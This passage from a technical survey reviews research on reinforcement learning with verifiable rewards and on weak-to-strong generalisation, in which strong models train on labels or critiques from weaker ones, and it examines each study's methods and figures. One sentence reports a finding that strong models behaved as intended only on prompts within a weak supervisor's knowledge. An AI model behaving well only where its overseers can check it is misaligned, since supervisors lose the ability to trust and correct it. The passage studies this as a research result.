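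Higher accuracy alone wouldn't show a gain in coverage. The starting model solved about 5% of three-function problems, and if it had the same 5% chance on each, it would solve 96% of them within 64 attempts. But Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also substantially raised pass@k on hard combinations, where it was near zero for the base model. They call the earlier findings a "reranking illusion", because the trained model can show little new skill on a benchmark full of problems the base model already covers.

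The skill still weakens as problems combine more functions. A model that applied each function correctly 80% of the time would solve 64% of two-function problems and 51% of three-function problems, well above this model's 27%.

Practising combinations also helped in other experiments. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of joined mathematics problems raised single-attempt accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model must learn the separate skills first. Llama-3.2-1B scored 37% on unfamiliar combinations when it learned the separate skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning, compared with 10% when it was fine-tuned directly on combined examples.

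Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested whether models were only getting better at longer problems. They drew each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that trained models succeeded with tree shapes they hadn't practised. The models first learned trees that split the work evenly, and some lopsided trees remained hard even at the same depth as easier ones.

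Practising skills separately does not seem to be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills but usually failed problems that required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than the reverse.

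The kind of combination also matters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves. The paper suggests that combining simulations is easier than combining mathematical skills because a program can join existing modules, whereas a proof may need a new idea. The model's success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* reports the same for mathematics problems that need a new strategy.

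### A curriculum at the edge of coverage

If RLVR fails because no rollout succeeds, a few worked solutions to the unsolved problems might start the process. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. Those that took more than 32 are "Frontier" problems, and those still unsolved after 256 are "Beyond".
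2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but also enough that it sometimes solves.

Coverage at 256 attempts rose an average of 9.8 points over the base models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 90 problems it had missed before and could no longer solve 21 others, a far better balance of gains and losses than Wu and colleagues found for any model.

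The size of the gain is doubtful because the starting scores are strangely low. On MATH500, Cai and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 17.7% in one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured the same base model at 34.5%. Ordinary RLVR raised the score to 24.0% for Cai and colleagues, whose curriculum reached 63.9%, and to 74.4% for Yue and colleagues. Coverage after the curriculum was 95.9%, slightly below the 96.2% that Yue and colleagues found for the base model.

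Another of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored 0% on AIME 2024 in one attempt, although Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge mathematical reasoning. Models of this type write long solutions, and a tight length limit would cut off many of these solutions before the answer. Cai and colleagues don't state a limit, but if there was one, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within it.

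The teacher's solutions bring in reasoning from outside, so the result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. The paper compares the full method only with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so it doesn't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of careful problem selection. The result does support the view that a shortage of successful rollouts holds RLVR back. Correct rollouts from a different model could also make up that shortage.

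### What the dispute turns on

Whether training makes a problem newly solvable depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten per attempt. The base model would almost certainly fail in 1,000 attempts, so the ability would look new, but it would almost certainly succeed in ten million, so the same training would look like sharpening. In either case, the problem has become solvable for someone who can make only 1,000 attempts.

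Results also depend on how much of a task the base model saw in pretraining. Most of the evidence against RLVR comes from competition mathematics, which base models have seen a great deal of and can rarely be said to start from zero on. Yuan and colleagues used functions that no model could have seen. Two related studies train a small model from scratch on known rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The setup in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lets researchers check whether each step follows a known rule, is a valid shortcut that the model never saw in pretraining, or is a mistake. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. These are toy tasks, but researchers know what the base model had learned before reinforcement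 learning began.

The remaining issue is whether there are stepping-stone problems, which the model can sometimes solve and which prepare it for harder ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning directly on chains of three to five arithmetic problems did not improve, although they could do each part. The same training worked after the models were fine-tuned on two-part examples. This result may be compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result, although the paper presents the two as being in tension. Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems, and their model could already solve a few three-function problems, so some groups of rollouts would have contained a success.

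*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much the starting point can matter. On problems that chain four string functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Fine-tuning on combined examples first brought accuracy to 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the total training tokens. On an easier set of functions, the corresponding figures were 48% and 61%.

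Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds after such a start. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, worked with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that write programs to transform grids of coloured cells. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the depth of combination that models learn in fine-tuning but can't increase it, whereas *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning took models from two-part examples to longer chains. Ma and Anand attribute the ability to combine to fine-tuning on examples that no shorter program could reproduce. They found that a handful of these were more effective than ten times as many examples with shortcuts.

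Researchers can make string-function tasks gradually harder by adding one function at a time, but a mathematics problem that needs an entirely new method may have no easier version that teaches that method.

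## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and critiques

Reinforcement learning with an outside check needs a program that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For many tasks no such program exists, and people's judgement becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. A developer may then have to train a strong model on labels from a weaker source that is often wrong. If the strong model becomes more accurate than that source, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalisation.

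Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term "weak-to-strong generalization" in December 2023. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

### The original experiment

For each task, the experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, using half of the training data. This model is the weak supervisor.
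2. The weak supervisor labelled the other half. The researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to measure its strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 100%.

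In this example, the student scores 10 points higher than its teacher but 10 points lower than the same model trained on correct labels. In the standard experiment, the student nearly always scores between those two. The experiment therefore shows that flawed labels can draw out ability a model already has, but not that a weak model can raise a strong one above the level it would reach with correct labels.

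Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was a group of 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move, and the third was reward modelling, in which it predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

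| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear gain |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination, but the gains varied too much to summarize in one number. The reward modelling result matters most for the original question because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences.

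Two further tests support the view that weak labels bring out ability the strong model already has. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the answer from a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72% of the time before the model was fine-tuned and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activity. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

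One objection is that the pretraining text already contained people's answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by testing DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A classifier built on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 41%. The effect therefore does not require a model to have seen the labels in pretraining.

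### Getting more from the same weak labels

Plain fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. The combined loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

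Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.7. With α at 0.75, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, because the student's own prediction rounds to 0. The student therefore moves slightly further from its supervisor.

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The added term is a form of self-training, so it helps when the student's own judgement is better than the labels but can reinforce the student's mistakes otherwise. It also suits only tasks with a few possible answers. To stop the student from drifting towards a single answer, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes",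 which can't be done when the output is an essay or a proof.

A different method, bootstrapping, helped on the chess puzzles. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes up to the strongest model. This recovered more of the gap than training the strongest model directly on the weakest model's labels, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

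For reward modelling, both the student and the ceiling model had an extra round of fine-tuning without labels, on the text of the chatbot conversations. This increased the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. None of the methods worked on all three kinds of task.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separate two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student gives the right answer to examples that its teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples that its teacher didn't label at all. ("Coverage" here means the share of examples that have a label and is unrelated to pass@k.)

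In one example, the teacher consists of two rules for classifying reviews. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by learning the same two words, but it then repeats the teacher's mistakes and can only guess about the other reviews. A student built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text beats the rules on the reviews they label and does reasonably well on the rest, because of what it already learned from pretraining.

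The theory explains this through neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same review. Suppose the teacher has labelled 100 positive reviews, 80 of them correctly, and the student always gives neighbours the same answer. Suppose also that the 20 mislabelled reviews have 40 neighbours among the correctly labelled ones. If the student copies all 20 errors, it also gets the 40 neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with its training labels 40 times. If it classifies every review correctly, it disagrees only 20 times. Training it to match the weak labels as closely as possible therefore favours the correct answers.

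Lang and colleagues call the required property of the data "expansion". For every sufficiently large set U of mislabelled examples, the set of its neighbours N(U) must satisfy

P(N(U) | correctly labelled) > c · P(U | mislabelled)

In the example, all the mislabelled reviews together reach half of the correctly labelled ones, so the condition holds for that set with any c below one half. If the condition also holds for smaller sets, copying errors hurts the student more than it helps whenever c is at least 20/80, or one quarter.

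The theory also assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the labelled examples in each class, and that the student usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer. Earlier theories of this type required the student to do so always. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, and they found evidence of it in limited experiments on real data.

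Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the size of the gain to the student's misfit, which is how far its predictions remain from the teacher's labels after training. For predicting numbers, with squared error as the measure, the relationship is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Suppose two paraphrases of a review both deserve a score of 5, and the teacher gives them 4 and 8. The teacher's average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If the student must give both the same score, it fits the teacher's labels best by giving each a 6. The student's average squared error is then 1, which is lower than the teacher's by 4, the average squared difference between their scores.

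This result assumes that the student can represent the correct function, that it can also represent the average of any two functions it can represent, and that training finds the best fit to the teacher's labels. In practice, these conditions describe training a final layer on top of fixed pretrained representations. If the student could learn to give the scores 4 and 8, both the disagreement and the gain would be zero. When the assumptions fail, disagreement doesn't prove a gain, because a student may depart from its teacher's labels for the wrong reasons. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result from squared error to measures of the difference between probability distributions, again under certain assumptions.

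These guarantees do not cover the changes that full fine-tuning makes to a model's internal representations. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses this process in two-layer networks. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the reward for each task depends on one weighted sum of them. The weights define a direction that the network must learn. During pretraining, the strong network has learned a smaller space of s dimensions that contains the direction, but it hasn't learned the direction itself. It generates inputs mostly from this space, the weak network scores them, and the strong network trains on a transformed version of the scores.

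Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the strong network's neurons learn the direction from a number of samples roughly proportional to s^(3/2), regardless of d. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, weak-to-strong training brought suitable neurons close to the right direction within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores had not found that direction after 20 million steps. It also pulled neurons that served a related task away from their own direction, whereas weak-to-strong training left them almost unchanged.

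Much of this advantage probably comes from the choice of inputs. The ordinary version drew inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, while the weak-to-strong version drew them mainly from the 128 that mattered. The guarantee is also limited because the student's error in finding the direction can't fall below a level set partly by the weak network's own errors, so the proof doesn't show that the student beats its teacher at the teacher's own task. The student's advantage over the teacher is that it keeps other abilities the specialised teacher never had.

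The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a weak network that has already learned the target direction well, and a reward that stays the same when the weighted sum changes sign. It covers only the first layer of the strong network, so it describes which features the network learns, not how accurate its final rewards are.

### When the student copies the errors

With unlimited weak labels and enough capacity, a student trained to imitate its teacher would reproduce it exactly, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even with limited data. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once.

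Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. But the researchers found that point using correct labels, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest gave only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns against excessive training, and finds that good results depend on the weak model being accurate and its confidence matching its accuracy.

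Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. The mistakes of small models may be hard for large pretrained models to learn. Burns and colleagues caution that human mistakes could be easier to copy, since language models learn from human text and are good at predicting what people will say. If so, their experiments underestimate how hard it would be for humans to supervise stronger models.

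A student can also outperform its supervisor and still lose ability, and comparing only the two would miss the loss. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. When the supervisor was much weaker, some students scored lower after training on its labels than before.

In 2025, Wu and Sahai analysed linear classifiers with many more features than training examples. Such a classifier can fit every noisy label and still predict well on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. In their model, the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. As the problem grows, the student ends up either predicting accurately or guessing at random, depending on the structure of the features and the amount of weakly labelled data. The result concerns a simplified model with normally distributed inputs, so it doesn't show where the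 boundary between these outcomes lies for a language model.

Labels can also fail when the training examples differ from the ones the model needs to handle. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correctly labeled chess puzzles below a chosen difficulty. Lichess, which supplied the puzzles, rates them on the same scale as players. With cutoffs between 800 and 1,300, the models improved on average, and they often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. If people can label only the easier cases, even correct labels may not improve performance on the hardest ones.

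Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, cite a related failure reported in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025). Strong models in that paper behaved as intended on prompts within the weak supervisor's knowledge but not on prompts beyond it. An evaluation that used only the first kind of prompt would miss the problem.

### Learning to reason from weak solutions

A student learning to reason must produce whole solutions, so if it copies its teacher, it copies faulty steps as well as wrong answers. Yang, Ma and Liu tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), with Llama2-70b as the student and three smaller models as teachers. After plain fine-tuning on solutions by Gemma-2b, the smallest teacher, the student scored 10.0% on MATH, below Gemma-2b's own 11.6%.

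Yang and colleagues developed a two-stage method that uses no correct answers to the student's training questions:

1. Filtering by agreement. The weak model solves each question. The strong model also solves it, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples. If the two final answers match, both solutions go into the training data. On GSM8K, the researchers repeated this stage once with the newly trained models.
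2. Learning from contrasts. The fine-tuned student answers each question ten times. If at least six answers agree, the method treats that answer as correct. It then pairs the weak model's solution with one of the student's own, so that one solution in the pair has the accepted answer and the other doesn't. Training makes the student favour the first over the second.

The table gives single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K. The last column shows the better of two training methods for the second stage.

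| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, plain fine-tuning | Student after stage 1 | Student after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 68.4% | 72.2% |

With Gemma as supervisor, the first stage gained 26.99 points over plain fine-tuning, and the second added 8.49. The first gain reflects how poorly plain fine-tuning worked more than the value of the new training. With four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt and no training, the student already scored 56.5%, slightly more than after the first stage. Without examples, it scored at most 18.4%. A few flawed solutions were enough to show the model what to do, and a better choice of four raised its accuracy to 64.1%, again without training.

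The second stage added something beyond prompting with the original examples, but it depended on the weak model's solutions. With Llama2-7b as the original supervisor, accuracy fell by 0.2 points when Yang and colleagues built the pairs only from the student's own answers, whereas the same training method raised it by 3.6 points when they included the weak model's solutions.

Training on both models' solutions also raised coverage. With Gemma as supervisor, a student trained on both models' solutions solved 85.1% of GSM8K problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 80.1% for a student trained only on the strong model's. With a single attempt, the student trained on both did worse, solving 56.0% compared with 60.1%. Yang and colleagues started the second stage from the model with higher coverage because it provided more varied answers for preference training.

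The filter worked far better on easy problems than on hard ones. When the two models agreed on an answer to a GSM8K question, it was right 88% to 92% of the time. On MATH, with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the agreed answer was right only 46% of the time. With the other two supervisors, the models agreed on so few answers that the researchers added solutions on which they disagreed.

Yang and colleagues also report that the student outperformed its strong ceiling on the hardest MATH problems (levels 4 and 5). A difference in training may explain this. The ceiling model had only supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, while the student also had preference training, which taught it to avoid particular mistakes. Preference training with correct answers might have improved the ceiling model too.

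The advantage also disappears on the full MATH test, where the best student scored 17.0%, below the ceiling of about 17.8% implied by the published PGR figures. On GSM8K, the best student's 72.2% is effectively tied with the implied ceiling of about 72.0%. The experiment shows that training on correct solutions doesn't always bring out everything a model can do, but it doesn't show that the weak models taught the student reasoning beyond its existing ability.

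This kind of training may recover less ability in newer models. Yang and colleagues found that examples in the prompt brought out most of Llama3-70b's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that fine-tuning added little or did harm. On OlympicArena, a harder set of problems, their full method raised the model's accuracy to 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for plain fine-tuning and 11.8% for the supervisor, Llama3-8b-instruct. The gain over plain fine-tuning amounts to ten of the test's 313 problems.

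### Weak models as critics

A weak model that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution ignores one of the problem's conditions. In June 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed using weak models to criticise a strong model's answers instead of labelling them. The critic doesn't have to produce the right answer or find every error, as long as its feedback helps the strong model improve.

They first tested the idea without training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. In the table, each attempt is one complete cycle of these three steps, or a single answer where the strong model worked alone.

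| Test | Strong model and critic | One attempt, alone / with critic | Sixteen attempts, alone / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-14B and Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.5% / 52.0% | 83.8% / 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-14B and Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6% / 72.1% | 77.8% / 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% / 75.0% | 86.7% / 90.0% |

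The critic scored only 40% on the AIME problems by itself, but its advice improved the strong model's score. The improvement amounts to just two of the 60 problems, whether the model has one attempt or sixteen.

A cycle with a critic also requires two answers from the strong model, so it is fairer to compare eight cycles with sixteen plain answers. In that comparison, the critic still helped on GPQA (86.4% with the critic, 83.8% without) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%), but not on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%). Coverage on GPQA is a weak measure of ability, because each question has four options and sixteen random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

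Jin and colleagues then varied the quality of the advice by choosing one critique per question and reusing it for all of the strong model's first answers. For the "worst" version, they chose a critique that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, if they could find one. On GPQA, the "worst" critiques reduced coverage in sixteen attempts to 83.3%, slightly below the score without a critic, while the "best" critiques raised it to 92.4%.

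On IFEval, however, even the worst critiques gave a score of 88.0%, preserving about 10 of the 13 points gained with ordinary critiques. Much of the benefit there may come from the chance to revise an answer. The comparison has no run where the strong model revised its answers without a critique, or with one of its own, so it can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of the weaker model's critiques.

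### Training on critiques

The training method, on-policy critique distillation, tries to make the improvement permanent so that the model no longer needs a critic. Each round works as follows:

1. The strong model gives eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model writes a revision.
3. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
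4. The strong model reads its original answer with the critique in its prompt, and its probability for each next token becomes a target. The same model then trains to match those probabilities without seeing the critique.

In the last step, the strong model is therefore its own teacher, aided by the weak model's critiques. Each round produces new answers and critiques, so the critiques can address the strong model's mistakes as they change.

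Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4-14B on 2,500 instruction-following examples, with a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini as the critic. Average single-attempt accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. The share of prompts the model got right at least once in eight attempts rose from 76.0% to a peak of 80.4%, but ended at 78.2%.

Qwen3-4B-Base was also trained on 129 science questions from GPQA, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic, and tested on another 121. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts varied between 66.1% and 76.9%, and was highest in the last round. The headline results combine the best value of each measure, so no single version of the model achieved both. Because there were so few questions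 and progress was so uneven, the evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for better instruction-following.

The method also needs more than weak supervision, because deciding whether to keep a critique requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. A developer who knows which answers are correct could use that information for ordinary reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues report neither a comparison with that approach nor a strong ceiling, so their results don't show how much of the training gain came from the critiques. On tasks where nobody can check the revised answer, the method would need another way to separate useful critiques from misleading ones.

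## Using a weaker model as a contrast instead of a target

A student trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms that model only as long as it doesn't copy the model's mistakes. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by training the student on the difference between the weak model and another model, instead of training it to match the weak model. The other model is usually smaller or an earlier version of the weak model. The difference between two poor models can be useful if they share most of their faults, because the shared faults cancel.

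On-policy distillation shows what happens when a weak model is the target. The student writes its own answers, and at each token the teacher supplies its probabilities for what should come next. The student then trains to match those probabilities. The teacher therefore corrects the student in situations that the student actually reaches, which a fixed set of teacher-written solutions can't do. The usual loss is

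L = E[Σ_t KL(π_S(· | s_t) ‖ π_T(· | s_t))]

Here s_t is the question plus the tokens written so far, π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and the average runs over answers that the student samples. The divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Researchers call this form the reverse KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first. The loss reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every point. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the right one has a probability of 80% under the student and 60% under the teacher. The loss there is about 0.09, and training can bring it to zero only by lowering the student to 60%.

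In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and then distilled it into an 8-billion-parameter one that had not had this training. On AIME 2024, the teacher scored 42.5% and the student started at 25.6%. The student passed the teacher within 30 updates and then fell back towards the teacher's level.

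Park and colleagues suspect that unusually long answers caused the brief peak, so the fall is weak evidence of a pull towards the teacher. The student's writing style, which they measured using 101 features such as connectives and sentence length, is better evidence. In all five categories of features, the distilled student wrote more like a GRPO-trained copy of itself than like the teacher after 30 updates, but more like the teacher after 150.

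### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They treated the larger model's answer as the better of the two and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

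L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

π_ref is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If training halves the probability of y⁺ and cuts that of y⁻ to a tenth, the bracket equals log 5, or about 1.6, and the loss goes down. The probability that both answers lose goes to other answers, some of which may be better than either. Fine-tuning on y⁺, by contrast, always pulls the student towards it.

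The trained model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues had tuned Tülu 3 from the same starting model with help from much stronger models, including GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues also found that preference training on pairs of weak answers could improve a model even when fine-tuning on such answers made it worse.

They prove for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, that the gap in performance between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Such a classifier is a list of weights, and its accuracy depends on how closely the direction of that list matches the ideal one. A small example shows why a difference can help:

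- The ideal direction is (1, 0, 0), and the student's weights are (0.9, 0, 0.44). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.
- The teachers' weights are (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.3, 0.95, 0), with cosines of about 0.5 and 0.3.
- The better teacher minus the worse one is (0.2, −0.08, 0). Adding this to the student gives (1.1, −0.08, 0.44), with a cosine of 0.93.

Copying the better teacher would have taken the student from 0.90 down to 0.5. The difference between the teachers helps because their large errors lie in the same direction and nearly cancel. But that difference includes every way the two models differ, including habits unrelated to quality. If the larger model also writes longer answers, preference training may teach the student to do the same.

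### Mixing an old checkpoint into the loss

Ordinary training produces weaker models as a by-product, since every saved checkpoint is a less capable version of the final model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use one of these to improve fine-tuning. Their method, WMSS, has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a base model for one pass through the data. The base model becomes the weak model and the fine-tuned one the strong model.
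2. They measure how uncertain both models are on each training example. They then sample a new training set that favours examples on which the strong model is uncertain, with small extra weights for those where its uncertainty has changed since the start.
3. They train on the selected examples with a mixture of the two models' predictions, and keep only the strong model at the end.

The mixture combines the models' logits, the scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities:

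z_mix = λ · z_strong + (1 − λ) · z_weak

The loss is the negative log-probability that this mixture gives to the correct token. The weak model is therefore never a target.

Under this kind of loss, the push against a wrong token is proportional to the token's probability, so ordinary fine-tuning almost stops correcting a wrong token once the model gives it a low probability. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the right one's logit is 4 higher than the wrong one's in the strong model but only 1 higher in the weak model. The strong model gives the wrong token a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, and the weak model gives it 26.9%. Mixing the two models' logits equally reduces the strong model's margin to 2.5 and raises the wrong token's probability to 7.6%.

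The gradient on the mixture is then more than four times as large as in ordinary fine-tuning. The strong model makes up only half of the mixture, so it receives half of that gradient, 0.038, which is about twice the 0.018 it receives in ordinary fine-tuning.

If the weak model's margin is 3 instead of 1, the mixture gives the wrong token a probability of 2.9%, and the strong model's share of the gradient is 0.015, less than it would get without mixing. In this example, mixing increases the strong model's gradient only if the weak model's margin is below about 2.6. The halving of the gradient may matter less in practice than this suggests, because it applies to every token and the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts its step to the usual size of the gradients. The main effect is then to shift training towards tokens on which the weak model is still unsure.

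Chen and colleagues found that the two models must differ enough. They paired the strong model, saved at step 218, with earlier checkpoints. Using the base model or the step-50 checkpoint as the weak model worked about equally well, but using the step-200 checkpoint lowered accuracy to 48.4% on MATH500 and 74.2% on GSM8K. The calculation above would predict slower learning, but it doesn't explain so large a fall.

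The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after a total of two passes through the data. The middle column shows the best of four other training methods for each model.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other method | WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.2% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.9% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
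| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7% | 52.1% | 54.1% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning on programming benchmarks were 2.4 to 4.4 points. All of these results come from single training runs. On three of the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 54.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 56.3% with only the selection of examples, 58.2% with only the mixing, and 59.9% with both, so the mixing contributes more than the selection.

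It is less clear that the old checkpoint's mistakes cause the improvement. The training algorithm updates both models, although one appendix of the paper describes the weak model as fixed. When Chen and colleagues froze the base model, without the selection step, accuracy on MATH500 ended at 63.2%, compared with 68.8% when both models trained. Two models that learn together to produce one correct prediction are a small ensemble, which may explain some of the benefit.

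Chen and colleagues also compared WMSS with a DPO model trained on its own right and wrong answers. On AIME 2025, WMSS scored 18.0% to DPO's 14.2% with one attempt, and 33.3% to 30.0% with 64. On MATH500, it scored 75.3% to DPO's 70.9% with one attempt, but the two were almost equal with 64, at 93.2% for WMSS and 93.4% for DPO. WMSS's advantage over DPO was therefore larger in single-attempt accuracy than in coverage.

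### Adding a small model's improvement to a large one

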